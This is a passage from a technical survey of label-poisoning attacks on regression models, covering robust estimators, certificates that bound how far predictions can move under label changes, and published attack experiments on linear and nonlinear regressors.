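No estimator can tolerate half the labels being false if the attacker knows the features, the true labels and the method. The attacker can make half the labels fit a different line, and nothing in the data then shows which line is the true one. Even when fewer than half are false, more data cannot remove the error completely. Suggala and colleagues point out that the prediction error cannot in general fall below the order of ασ, where α is the share of false labels and σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise.

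Karmalkar and Price give an exact limit for least absolute deviations when the attacker changes only labels. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the method tolerates any share of false labels below 23.9%. To show this, they compare the true coefficients with an alternative that differs from them by v. Without noise, moving to the alternative adds |xᵢ·v| to the absolute error on each true example and removes at most |xᵢ·v| from the error on each false one. The alternative can therefore match or lower the total error only if the false examples account for at least half of Σ|xᵢ·v|. Under a normal distribution, the 23.9% of values largest in magnitude account for half of that sum. With noise, the error in the estimated coefficients stays proportional to the average size of the noise, and grows as the share of false labels nears the limit.

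They also prove that this method cannot do better, using an attack that sets the labels of largest magnitude to zero. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether any fast algorithm could tolerate every share of false labels below 50%. Many proven limits are far lower. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022) guarantees recovery for one method when up to 0.36% of labels are false, though the method may tolerate more.

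A percentile swap is close to the worst case for least absolute deviations because it changes exactly the most extreme labels. The earlier derivation for least squares extends to this method under the same assumptions of symmetry and linearity. The slopes reach zero when the swapped labels hold half of the total absolute distance from the centre. For normally distributed labels, this happens when 12.0% are swapped at each end, or 23.9% in all, which is the same limit that Karmalkar and Price found. Least-squares slopes reach zero at 6.2% at each end, because squaring the distances gives the tails more weight. For uniform labels, the limits at each end are 14.6% for least absolute deviations and 10.3% for least squares. For Laplace labels, they are 9.3% and 3.4%.

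The next table gives the share of each true slope that remains after a swap, calculated for very large datasets in which features and labels are jointly normal.

| Share swapped at each end | Least squares | Least absolute deviations, no noise | Least absolute deviations, features explain 80% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 10% | −0.30 | 1 | 0.36 |

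Switching to absolute errors therefore removes most of the damage from a 5% swap, but the exact recovery in the noiseless column is unrealistic. No method that only discards data can undo all of the damage. Even if an analyst removed exactly the swapped labels in the 5% case, least squares on the remaining 90% would give only 89% of the true slope, because the examples with the highest and lowest labels would be missing.

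### When features may be false too

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, let the attacker inspect the data and replace any share ε of the examples, features and labels alike. Their algorithm, SEVER, works on gradients. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by its residual, and it measures how the example pulls on the weights. False examples can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. SEVER repeats four steps:

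1. Fit the model by ordinary means.
2. Compute each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared component in that direction.
4. Remove some of the highest-scoring examples and return to the first step, until the variation falls below a threshold.

For linear regression, the theorem assumes that the ordinary noise is independent of the features and has variance 1, and that the features have limited spread and not too many extreme values (bounded fourth moments). The error in the estimated coefficients is then at most of order √ε, whatever the number of features. The attack model includes percentile swaps, since swapping labels is one way of replacing examples. But the constant in the error bound is unknown, so the theorem gives no percentage that an organisation could rely on. It also requires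 on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, which grows 32-fold when the number of features doubles.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a drug discovery dataset with 410 features and 3,084 training examples. With 410 features, d⁵ is about 10¹³, far more than the number of examples, so the evidence here comes from the experiment, not the theorem. They injected points with false features and labels, equal in number to 10% of the clean data. The test MSE was 1.42 with SEVER, between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other defences, and 1.23 on clean data. They did not test label-only attacks.

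SEVER can fail against label changes alone when the share of false labels is high. In the ten-point example, two swaps make 40% of the labels false. With the feature centred, the true points at x = 3 and x = 8 then have the highest scores. If SEVER removes two points per round, it deletes those first, then the true points at x = 4 and x = 7, and arrives at a slope of −0.985. A guarantee of order √ε is weak when ε is 0.4.

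### Curves instead of lines

Zhao and Wan (2024), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, drop the assumption of a straight line. Their attacker sees everything and changes up to q of N labels, leaving the features alone. To predict at a point x, their method looks at training examples within a distance h and picks the value s that minimises

Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) · ρ(yᵢ − s),

where ρ is a Huber loss and the weight K is zero beyond distance h. They assume that the true curve has a limited steepness, that training examples are neither too sparse nor too dense anywhere, and that very large noise is rare.

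For this method, the overall poisoning rate matters less than the rate near each prediction, because the estimate fails wherever more than half of the nearby labels are false. In one illustration, the true curve is one full sine wave and the training set has 10,000 examples. With 500 false labels, half around the peak and half around the trough, the estimate stays close to the curve. With 2,000 false labels, it has a large false spike at both places, although 80% of all labels are true.

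Zhao and Wan correct the spikes by replacing the estimate with the nearest curve that respects the steepness limit, so sound estimates on either side override those in the corrupted region. The corrected method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy for any q, but it requires a lot of computation when there are many features. They also prove that, at the worst point, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (q/N)^(1/(d+1)). With 10% of labels false, that expression is 0.32 for one feature and 0.79 for nine.

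Whether a percentile swap defeats the uncorrected method depends on the noise. Suppose an attacker swaps the top and bottom 5% of labels on the same sine curve, with h = 0.05. Without noise, the swapped labels are concentrated at the peak and the trough, where they make up half of the examples within reach, exactly the limit. With the noise that Zhao and Wan used, which has twice the variance of the curve, extreme labels occur all along the curve, and only about 16% of the labels near the peak are swapped. A swap is therefore most dangerous to a local method when the features predict the labels well.

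### How damage grows with the poisoning rate

A breakdown point marks where an estimator fails completely, but does not measure the damage below that point. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how error grows when a random share ε of the training examples is false. They prove that, for smooth training objectives with a unique best fit on clean data, the extra error generally grows as ε², so doubling ε quadruples the extra error.

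They then solve a model that departs from this rule, a ridge regression on data with many extreme values, in which the analyst clips each example's contribution at a level τ. The false examples have their own features and a label shifted in proportion to τ, so this is not a label-only attack. Raising τ keeps more of the genuine extremes but also gives the false examples more influence. With the best τ, the extra error grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when the number of features is proportional to the number of examples, and as ε^(2−2/q) when examples are far more plentiful. A smaller q means more extreme values. At q = 2, cutting the poisoning rate to a quarter halves the extra error in the first case and quarters it in the second.

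Halder and colleagues call the model stylised, and each of its examples has only one nonzero feature. It also assumes that false examples join a random sample of true ones, whereas a percentile swap erases the true labels at both extremes. Under the earlier formula for least squares, with normally distributed labels, raising the swap from 1% to 5% at each end multiplies the extra error by about 9, whereas an ε² law would give 25. The growth is slower because the most extreme labels do the most damage per label, and even a small swap includes them.

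### People who misreport their own labels

Some false labels come from the people the data describe. A homeowner may overstate a sale price to raise the model's valuation of the house, without wishing to damage the model for anyone else. This works under least squares because raising an example's label also raises its prediction. If an example has a leverage of 0.345 and its true label lies 1 unit above the fitted line, overstating the label by 2.9 units raises the prediction to the true value.

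Minimizing absolute rather than squared errors can remove the incentive to misreport a label. Suppose five people report the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the model predicts a single number for all of them. Least squares predicts the mean, 30, and the person whose true value is 40 can raise the prediction to 40 by reporting 90. Least absolute deviations predicts the median, also 30. Reporting 90 leaves that prediction unchanged, and reporting less than 30 moves it further from 40.

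Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*, extended this from medians to regression. They proved that if each person supplies one label and cares only about the prediction error on that example, fitting the model by minimizing absolute error makes truthful reporting optimal, under mild conditions on the functions the model may use and on how it breaks ties.

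The result no longer holds when one participant supplies several labels. Suppose one hospital holds the labels 0, 0 and 1, another holds 1 and 1, and the model again predicts a single number. The median of all five is 1, which gives the first hospital a total error of 2. If that hospital reports its label of 1 as 0, the median becomes 0 and its total error on its true labels falls to 1. The theorem also does not apply to a homeowner who only wants the highest possible valuation. Absolute-error fitting limits how far that person's single label can move the model, but the homeowner loses nothing by overstating it.

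## Proofs that a prediction survives a given number of label changes

A certificate is a proof about one prediction by a model fitted to one dataset. In its simplest form, it guarantees that if an attacker changes at most k labels, each by at most Δ, the prediction changes by no more than ε. It is computed from the dataset's features and labels, so it needs no assumption about where the data came from, and ε is a known number in the label's units, such as dollars or degrees. By contrast, the theorems about robust estimators cover every dataset that meets their assumptions, and many leave a constant in the bound unknown.

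A prediction can have a certificate even if the fitting method is not robust. Least squares has a breakdown point of 0, but its predictions can still have certificates because the limit Δ excludes the enormous label changes that break it. A certificate also does not show that a prediction is accurate. A useless model that ignores its training labels and always predicts 5 has a perfect certificate, with ε = 0.

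### The worst k changes under least squares

Each training label has a fixed weight zᵢ in a least-squares prediction, so adding δᵢ to label i moves the prediction by zᵢδᵢ. Meyer and colleagues use this to find the worst attack without trying out combinations of labels:

1. Compute the weight zᵢ of every label in the prediction.
2. For each label, take the permitted change that raises the prediction most, and multiply it by zᵢ.
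3. Add up the k largest products.

The same steps with the signs reversed give the largest possible fall. Both answers are exact because no attack within the limits can move the prediction further, and changing the chosen k labels moves it that far. If every label can move by up to Δ in either direction, the worst case is Δ times the sum of the k largest absolute weights.

In the ten-point example, the weights in the prediction at x = 10 are

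zᵢ = 0.1 + 4.5(xᵢ − 5.5)/82.5.

The largest weights are 0.345 for the label at x = 10, 0.291 at x = 9, 0.236 at x = 8 and 0.182 at x = 7. Changing two labels by at most 1 each can therefore move the prediction by at most 0.345 + 0.291 = 0.636. If the analyst tolerates a movement of 1, the prediction survives any three such changes, which move it by at most 0.873, but four could move it by 1.055. A prediction near the middle of the data is safer because its weights are more even. At x = 5, two changes of 1 move the prediction by at most 0.248.

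The permitted change can differ from label to label. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a company that may have underpaid each of its female employees by up to $2,000. The analyst then allows increases of $0 to $2,000 in the women's salaries and no change in the men's. Similarly, an organisation that trusts all but one of its data suppliers can allow changes only to that supplier's labels. If only the labels at x = 1 to 5 could be false, changing two labels by 1 each would move the prediction at x = 10 by at most 0.236 instead of 0.636.

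### How many predictions have a certificate

Meyer and colleagues tested the method on survey records from Wisconsin, with 26,153 training examples and a person's income as the label. They counted a prediction as certified if no permitted attack could change it by more than $2,000. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that were certified.

| Largest change to a label | 1% of labels changed | 2% | 5% | 10% |
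|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| $2,000 | 100 | 96.6 | 84.1 | 35.2 |
| $4,000 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 14.2 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 69.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratio of the two dollar amounts matters, so the last row also describes label changes of up to $50,000 with a tolerance of $10,000.

The second row shows how unevenly the predictions depend on the training data. When the largest change equals the tolerance, a prediction passes only if the k largest weights add up to 1 or less. At 10%, about 65% of predictions fail, so for most people in the test set, the most heavily weighted tenth of the training labels has a combined weight above 1. Swapping the lowest incomes with the highest would change labels by far more than $10,000, and with changes that large, almost no predictions are certified at 2%.

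The other datasets in the study involve classification, where an attack flips labels and a certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. With 1% of labels flipped, Meyer and colleagues certified 84.4% of predictions on images of the digits 1 and 7, 72.8% on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, and 50.7% on a two-class version of the income data.

A stronger ridge penalty raises these shares but can make predictions worse. On the two-class income data, it raised the certified share at 1% from 50.7% to 81.0% and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. In the ten-point example, a penalty that halves the slope reduces the worst movement at x = 10 from 0.636 to 0.418, but it also lowers the prediction from 10 to 7.75.

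### A faster but looser bound

The exact method repeats its calculation for every new case. Meyer and colleagues also offer a shortcut that finds the lowest and highest value each coefficient could take after k label changes, then combines those ranges for each new case. On a laptop, certifying 10,000 predictions on the two-class income data took 442 seconds with the exact method and 22 seconds with the shortcut.

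The shortcut never certifies a prediction wrongly, but it misses many safe ones because it assumes all the coefficients can take their worst values at once, which usually no single attack can achieve. In the ten-point example, two label changes of 1 can move the slope by up to 0.109 and the constant by up to 0.733, so the shortcut allows a movement of 1.82 at x = 10, almost three times the true maximum. Measuring x from its average before fitting reduces the bound to 0.69. The shortcut misses more safe predictions as the number of features grows. On artificial classification data with 10% of labels flipped, it certified 60.2% of predictions with three features, against 79.1% for the exact method. With five features, the figures were 31.7% and 74.7%.

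### When the labels on file may already be false

An analyst usually doesn't know whether the labels have already been attacked, but a certificate is valid either way. If at most k labels are false, and each true value lies within the permitted changes, then the calculation covers the true labels. The prediction that a clean dataset would have given must therefore lie within the calculated limits.

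Suppose an attacker has swapped the labels at x = 1 and x = 10, and the model now predicts 5.58 at x = 10. If an analyst knows only that true labels lie between 1 and 10, and assumes that at most two are false, they can calculate that the clean prediction lies between 1.60 and 10.00. The clean prediction is actually 10, the upper limit of that range.

The calculation does not show which labels are false, because it gives no reason to prefer one end of the range to the other. The changes that raise the prediction to 10 undo the swap, but those that lower it to 1.60 alter the labels at x = 8 and x = 9, which are true.

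The guarantee also no longer holds if the attack exceeds the stated limits. A certificate for two label changes of at most 1 each limits the prediction's movement to 0.636, but this swap changes two labels by 9 each and moves the prediction by 4.42. If the attacker also swaps the labels at x = 2 and x = 9, four labels are false. An analyst who still assumes two would calculate an upper limit of about 8.3, which excludes the correct answer. Choosing k and Δ therefore requires outside knowledge, such as how many records one supplier could have altered.

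### Medians of models fitted to separate data

The exact method depends on the formula for least squares. Hammoudeh and Lowd certify predictions from any kind of model by fitting many copies to separate parts of the data and taking the median of their predictions. An altered example can affect only the copy trained on it, so an attacker has to corrupt enough copies to move the median.

Suppose five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the analyst wants to be sure that the median stays at or below 5.4. Four of the predictions are below the limit. In the worst case, one altered example turns the prediction of 2 into an enormous number. The median rises from 4 to 5, which is still acceptable. A second altered example can do the same to the prediction of 3, and the median becomes 6. The median therefore survives one change. In general, with an odd number T of models, of which m predict at or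 below the limit, the median survives

R = m − (T + 1)/2

changes. For a lower limit, the analyst counts the predictions above it, and the smaller of the two results applies.

Hammoudeh and Lowd reduce regression to classification by treating each model's prediction as a vote on whether the answer is within the limit. The median is within the limit exactly when a majority of the votes are yes, so existing certificates for majority votes among classifiers apply to regression without further proof.

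The ten points can be divided into five pairs: x = 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 10. The line through each pair predicts 10 at x = 10, so R = 5 − 3 = 2. Swapping the labels at x = 1 and x = 10 corrupts two of the five lines, but the median prediction stays at 10, whereas ordinary least squares fell to 5.58. The second swap corrupts two more lines, and the median drops to 2.8. Lines through two points work here only because the labels contain no noise.

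Hammoudeh and Lowd count insertions and deletions of whole examples. Changing a label counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a certificate for R changes covers only R/2 false labels. But if the rule that assigns examples to models uses only their features, an example stays with the same model when its label changes. Each false label then affects one model, and the certificate covers R false labels.

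### Certified sizes and lost accuracy

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested five regression tasks: house prices in Ames and in Austin, diamond prices, air temperatures, and life expectancy. They required predictions to be within 15% of the true value for prices, 3 degrees Celsius for temperatures, and 3 years for life expectancy. Their score is stricter than that of Meyer and colleagues, because a prediction passes only if it is accurate before any labels are changed and stays accurate after R changes. The table gives results for the simplest version of their method, which trains each model on separate data.

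| Task | Training examples | Accurate with one ordinary model | Number of models | Certified for 1 change | Certified for more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 2,600 | 90.4% | 251 | 63.1% | 37.1% for 40 |
| Austin | 12,000 | 71.3% | 701 | 43.9% | 25.3% for 80 |
| Diamonds | 48,000 | 73.6% | 1,001 | 75.2% | 24.7% for 300 |
| Temperature | 308,000 | 85.9% | 3,001 | 86.7% | 25.7% for 1,200 |
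| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 92.7% | 201 | 62.9% | 23.3% for 60 |

The loss of accuracy depends on how much data each model gets. In the temperature task, each model still has about 100 examples, and splitting the data does not reduce accuracy. In Ames, each model has only about ten examples, with 253 features. Using 25 models instead of 251 raises the share of predictions certified against one label change from 63.1% to 82.3%, but R then cannot exceed 12.

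The same arithmetic limits the method on datasets of any size, because the number of models has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. The median of T models survives at most (T − 1)/2 changes, so covering a poisoning rate of p in n training examples takes more than 2pn models. Each model trains on fewer than 1/(2p) examples on average. That is fewer than 50 examples at a rate of 1% and fewer than five at 10%, the rate produced by swapping the top and bottom 5% of labels.

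Hammoudeh and Lowd recover part of the loss by letting the models share training data. In Ames, with each model still training on a twenty-fifth of the data, this raised the share of predictions certified to survive eight label changes from 57.4% to 69.6%. The method required 425 models instead of 25. It also required solving an optimisation problem for each prediction, for which they allowed up to 20 minutes, while the simple version only counts predictions.

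Their main result, certifying half of the predictions at 1% corruption, uses a version of the method that also checks whether each model withstands the removal of one example. That check covers only deletions, so the figure does not apply to changed labels.

A nearest-neighbour version suits label-only attacks better. It predicts the median label of the closest training examples. Changing a label changes one of the values used to compute the median but not which examples are closest, so each false label counts as one change in the formula for R. Hammoudeh and Lowd used about half of the dataset as neighbours, which makes the median very hard to change but often inaccurate as a prediction. In Ames, 54.3% of predictions were accurate, and about 30% remained certified when 4% of the training data was corrupted. In the temperature task, only 23.8% were accurate before any corruption.

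### Attackers who watch the model train

These certificates all assume that the attacker makes the changes before training starts. Some models keep updating as new examples arrive, which lets an attacker observe the model and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the damage in this setting. They assume that each new example is false with probability p, and that the attacker chooses the false examples from a permitted set after seeing the current weights. The bound applies to the average loss over a long run, so it does not guarantee that any particular prediction survives.

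To obtain the bound, the analyst picks a function λ of the weights θ and finds the largest possible value, C, of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all weights and all permitted false examples. Here ℓ is the loss, θ′ stands for the weights after the next update, and E is the average over what may arrive. The loss at any step is then at most C plus the expected drop in λ at that step. Over many steps these drops cancel out except for the first and last values of λ, so the average loss cannot exceed C. Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, but a poor one gives a loose bound.

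A model with no features shows how tight the bound can be. It predicts one number θ, and each new label moves θ a fraction η of the way towards it. Suppose the true labels are all 0 and false ones can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Choosing λ(θ) = θ²/η bounds the average squared error by p² + ηp(1 − p). With p = 5% and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.0030. An attacker who always sends the label 1 causes an average squared error of 0.0027, so no cleverer attack can do much more damage.

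Bose and colleagues tested linear classifiers for pairs of image types, with 1% to 5% of the image data false, and estimates of a 20-dimensional mean. The strongest of three attacks on the classifiers always did less damage than the certificate allowed. The gap could be due to loose bounds or weak attacks. The certificate for classifiers comes from a convex optimisation problem with constraints for every honest example, so the computation grows with the dataset. They also fitted a linear model to numerical ratings of chatbot answers, but used a loss designed for classifiers, so their results do not include a certificate for least-squares regression with features.

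### Exact certificates for gradient training

Neural networks and many linear models are trained by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. Earlier certificates for this kind of training, such as Abstract Gradient Training, calculate a range for the weights after every step. As in the shortcut for least squares, the ranges include impossible combinations, and this overestimate grows with each step.

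*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing all of training as one optimisation problem. For each example, a yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker changes the label, and a numerical variable holds the new label. Further equations describe each gradient step, and the objective is the damage to the final model. Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and the solver also proves upper bounds that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds meet, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

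The regression test used a single linear layer and a diabetes dataset with 320 training examples and 10 features. Sosnin and colleagues allowed only the labels to change, by up to 0.5 each on 50 examples (a poisoning rate of 15.6%), and had the solver maximise the average training loss. The solver found the worst attack within a limit of one hour on eight processor threads. The attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. The training loss includes error measured against the false labels as well as the true ones, so part of the increase would appear even if the model's predictions did not change. The result also does not bound the error on new patients.

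Larger attacks can quickly exhaust the solver's time limit. On an artificial classification task with 100 examples and 9 features, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when five or fewer labels were flipped. The older range-based methods could not certify any test predictions in the classification experiments, so the new bounds were tighter even where they were not exact. Each certificate applies to only one training run, with fixed initial weights and order of examples, so retraining with a different random seed requires a new certificate.

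The worst label-only attack on a single prediction by a linear model can be found without such a search. When the loss is the squared error and the features are fixed, each gradient step adds fixed multiples of the labels to a linear function of the current weights. After any number of steps, the prediction is still a constant plus a weighted sum of the labels, and the worst k changes are again those with the largest products of coefficient and permitted change. Meyer and colleagues call their method's reliance on the least-squares formula a major limitation, but the method also works here once the analyst has traced each label's coefficient through training. It does not work for models with hidden layers, because their predictions are not linear in the labels.

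## Experiments that attack regression models through their labels

The derivations so far are exact for ten points and for idealised large datasets. Experiments measure the damage on real features, which rarely meet those assumptions. But most published experiments change features as well as labels, so their largest figures may overstate the damage an attacker could do by changing labels alone.

### Searching for the most harmful points

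Jagielski and colleagues injected false points into datasets of house prices, interest rates on loans from the Lending Club platform, and doses of the drug warfarin. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. They scaled all features and labels to between 0 and 1, and tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20%.

Their attack tackles the two-level problem described earlier, in which the attacker picks the points and the victim then fits the model to them. It has four steps:

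1. Copy randomly chosen training examples and give the copies false labels.
2. Take one false point and calculate how a small change in its features, and in some versions its label, would alter the error of the refitted model.
3. Move the point in the direction that raises the error, keep every value between 0 and 1, and refit the model.
4. Do the same for the other false points, and go round again until the error stops growing.

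For least squares, the effect of the label has a simple form. Let W be the average squared gap between the predictions of the poisoned model θ and the clean model θ′. With a single false point (x_c, y_c),

∂W/∂y_c is proportional to f(x_c, θ) − f(x_c, θ′).

If the false label has already pulled the prediction at x_c above its clean value, raising the label further always does more damage. The most harmful label therefore lies at one end of the permitted range.

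An attacker who alters existing labels also does the most damage with extreme values. Changing the labels by δ raises the MSE on the true training labels by δᵀHδ/n, where H is the hat matrix. This increase is a convex function of δ, so it is largest when every altered label is at one of its limits. A percentile swap uses only values that already occur in the data, so it usually does less damage than the worst possible change to the same labels.

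### How much of the damage comes from the labels

Jagielski and colleagues report attacks that raised test MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. For ridge regression on house prices, the factor was 60. These attacks all set the features as well as the labels, so neither figure measures the effect of a label-only attack.

The table compares versions of the attack by their test MSE for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%, which gives some idea of what the labels contribute. The false label starts as either 1 − y or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. The search maximises the error on either the clean training examples or a separate validation set.

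| Starting label | What the search adjusts | Error it maximises | House prices | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Features | Training | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Rounded | Features | Training | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| 1 − y | Features and label | Training | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Rounded | Features and label | Training | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| 1 − y | Features and label | Validation | 0.369 | Not reported |
| Rounded | Features and label | Validation | Not reported | 0.038 |

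Rounding the starting labels, with the rest of the set-up unchanged, multiplies the MSE by 3.2 on the house-price data and by 1.2 on the loan data. Of the comparisons in these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels, but the features also differ because each search then adjusts them to suit its own labels.

Adjusting the labels during the search adds much less. In the matched pairs for these two datasets, the largest gain is 18%, on house prices at a poisoning rate of 12%, and several pairs show no gain. The adjustment probably has so little effect because labels that start at 0 or 1 are already at a limit.

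Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adjusting features and labels together is most effective. They cite a 6.83-fold improvement, the ratio of 0.369 to 0.054 in the table. But those two attacks also maximise different errors, and the table has no attack on house prices that uses the validation error and adjusts only the features, so the gain could come mostly from the change of error. For ridge regression on loans, their best attack did not adjust the labels.

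A test on classification data gives some support to their view. They ran the attacks on PDF files labelled 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious, so a false label could take only one value. The improved attack did about as much damage as the basic one. Its extra harm in regression may therefore depend on the attacker's freedom to choose the false value, although the PDF files also differ from the other datasets in many ways.

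An MSE of 0.369 is extremely high for labels between 0 and 1, because a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an MSE of at most 0.25.

Ratios to the clean error are harder to interpret because they depend on how well the clean model fits. Suppose an attacker swaps the top and bottom 2% of normally distributed labels. Under the earlier rule for least squares, the same attack multiplies the MSE by 1.2 if the features explain half of the label variance, by 1.9 if they explain 80%, and by 5.3 if they explain 95%. Similarly, the attacks that Jagielski and colleagues tested performed worse on the loan data, which a linear model fits poorly even without an attack.

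Researchers also disagree about which error to maximise. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) present Nopt, an attack that injects points to maximise the loss over the whole poisoned training set, including the false points. They report that it produces larger errors than the earlier attack at the same poisoning rate. But a false point far from the regression line adds to this loss even if it barely moves the model, so a high loss need not mean worse predictions for real cases.

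### A fast attack that fails on nonlinear models

The search took 408 seconds to poison LASSO on house prices. Jagielski and colleagues also designed a faster attack, StatP, which took about a tenth of a second on the same data. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then gets the trained model's prediction at each point and sets the label to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from the prediction.

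StatP usually did less damage than the search, but it did 11% more on loans with LASSO. It worked about as well when the attackers prepared the points from a substitute dataset, with an MSE between 0.89 and 1.11 times that of the original attack. The search was less predictable with substitute data, which raised its MSE on house prices by 78% for LASSO and lowered it by 52% for ridge.

All of these attacked models were linear. Müller and colleagues also tried StatP on a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, which can all fit curves. Adding 10% false points raised the neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. They call this error the MSE in one place and the MAE in another, but the rise is about 8% either way.

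They explain that a nonlinear model can fit both the true and false points. Rounding all the features puts the false points in the corners of the feature space, where real examples are rare. A linear model has to shift its whole fit to match them, while a nonlinear model can adjust its predictions near the corners and stay accurate elsewhere. A label-only attack doesn't have this weakness because it attaches false labels to real examples.

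### Real features with flipped labels

Müller and colleagues attacked nonlinear models with Flip, which uses the flip to the bound described earlier. It searches a substitute dataset for the examples whose labels can move farthest, sets each of those labels to the opposite end of the permitted range, and adds the altered examples to the training data.

The published pseudocode compares each label with half the width of the label range instead of the midpoint, so anyone reusing it should first scale the labels to start at 0. With a range of 100 to 200, the threshold would be 50, and the attack would set every false label to the minimum. The error did not affect the experiments, because their labels ran from 0 to 1.

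Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets with between 2 and 248 features. Each had at least 1,000 examples, and they sampled 10,000 from any that had more. They set aside a quarter of each dataset for the attacker, and split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then added up to 10% of false examples to the training data and fitted seven models:

- Four linear models: ridge regression, LASSO, the elastic net and Huber regression.
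- Three nonlinear models: a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression.

They tuned each model by cross-validation on the poisoned data, as a victim unaware of the attack would do.

Adding 4% false examples roughly doubled the average MSE of most models, from about 0.003, and their error kept growing roughly linearly as the attackers added more. The attack harmed the neural network and kernel ridge regression about as much as the linear models, which supports the explanation for StatP's failure.

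Label manipulation had little effect on Huber regression and support vector regression, which both limit how much one wrong label can change the fit. The error of support vector regression still rose by 15% on the warfarin data. Huber regression failed against the poisoning points of Jagielski and colleagues because they chose the features as well as the labels, and the Huber loss does not limit the influence of the features.

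These results are averages of the MSE over 26 datasets, so the datasets with the largest errors affect them most. The average can double without the error doubling on every dataset.

### Flipped copies and percentile swaps

Of the attacks tested in large experiments, Flip is the closest to a label-only attack. Unlike a percentile swap, it leaves the true labels in the data, which limits the damage. In the ten-point example, injecting a point at x = 1 with label 10 and another at x = 10 with label 1 reduces the slope from 1 to 0.34, while swapping the two existing labels reduces it to 0.018. The MSE on the true labels is 3.6 after the injection and 7.95 after the swap.

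The difference between injecting a point and swapping a label could matter at least as much for flexible models. If an attacker injects a copy of the point at x = 1 with a false label of 10, the training data still contain the true label of 1, and a model that averages the two predicts 5.5. If the attacker swaps the label instead, only the false label remains, and the model can fit it exactly.

A swap also treats both ends of the label range equally, whereas Flip may not. House prices, for example, usually include many low values and a few very high ones. If the permitted range extends to the highest price, the labels farthest from the opposite limit are all low, and Flip raises them all to the maximum. Suppose the average label is 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding 4% more examples, all falsely labelled 1, raises the average to 0.231. If all predictions rose by the same amount, this alone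 would add 0.001 to the MSE, a third of the typical clean error in the experiment. A percentile swap cannot cause this damage because it leaves the average label unchanged.

Flip is also easier to notice than a swap, because an analyst who plots the labels may see that 4% of them equal the minimum or maximum.

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that swaps the lowest and highest percentiles of regression labels, so the expected damage comes from the derivation above. The derived factor of 1.9 for swapping 2% at each end is close to the average effect of adding 4% false examples with Flip, but this agreement depends on assuming that the features explain 80% of the label variance. Müller and colleagues published their code and used public datasets, so researchers could compare the swap with Flip on the same seven models.

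### Setting wine scores to ten

One experiment changes only existing labels. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) used data on 1,599 red wines, each with 11 measured features and a quality score from 0 to 10. Farokhi trained on half of the wines and tested on the other half. The experiment set a share β of the training scores to 10, then compared the test errors of linear models fitted with and without a penalty on large coefficients.

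The penalised models performed better when β was large and worse when there was no attack. Farokhi shows this in a graph but gives no numbers in the text. The trend was the same in a second attack on the same data, which replaced features with random values and left the scores unchanged.

The penalty comes from a worst-case argument. Farokhi looks for the model with the smallest error under the worst data distribution within a distance ρ of the observed one. An upper bound on that error gives the function to minimise:

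(1/n) Σ ½rᵢ² + ρ(X + 1)‖θ‖² + ρY‖θ‖.

Here X and Y are the largest sizes of the features and the label, and ‖θ‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. The guarantee holds only if ρ grows with the share of false examples and with how far they differ from the true ones. An analyst who knows neither has to guess ρ, and a high guess reduces accuracy if the data are clean.

The result may also depend on the direction of the attack. If the attacker picks the wines at random, setting a share β of the scores to 10 multiplies the slopes by 1 − β and raises the average label by β times its distance from 10. With an average score of 5.5 and β = 20%, predictions rise by 0.9 points on average. Farokhi's penalty applies to the constant as well as the slopes, so it pulls predictions down towards zero and offsets some of this rise. If the attacker had set the scores to 0 instead, both the attack and the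 penalty would have lowered predictions. A percentile swap leaves the average label unchanged, so the wine experiment is weak evidence that penalties help against swaps.

### Changing one weight

Some attackers want a particular false conclusion instead of a large error. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui calculate the best single point to inject to raise or lower one chosen weight in a least-squares model. The attacker chooses both the features and the label of the point, within a limit on their combined size, and could make an important feature look irrelevant or reverse the apparent direction of its effect.

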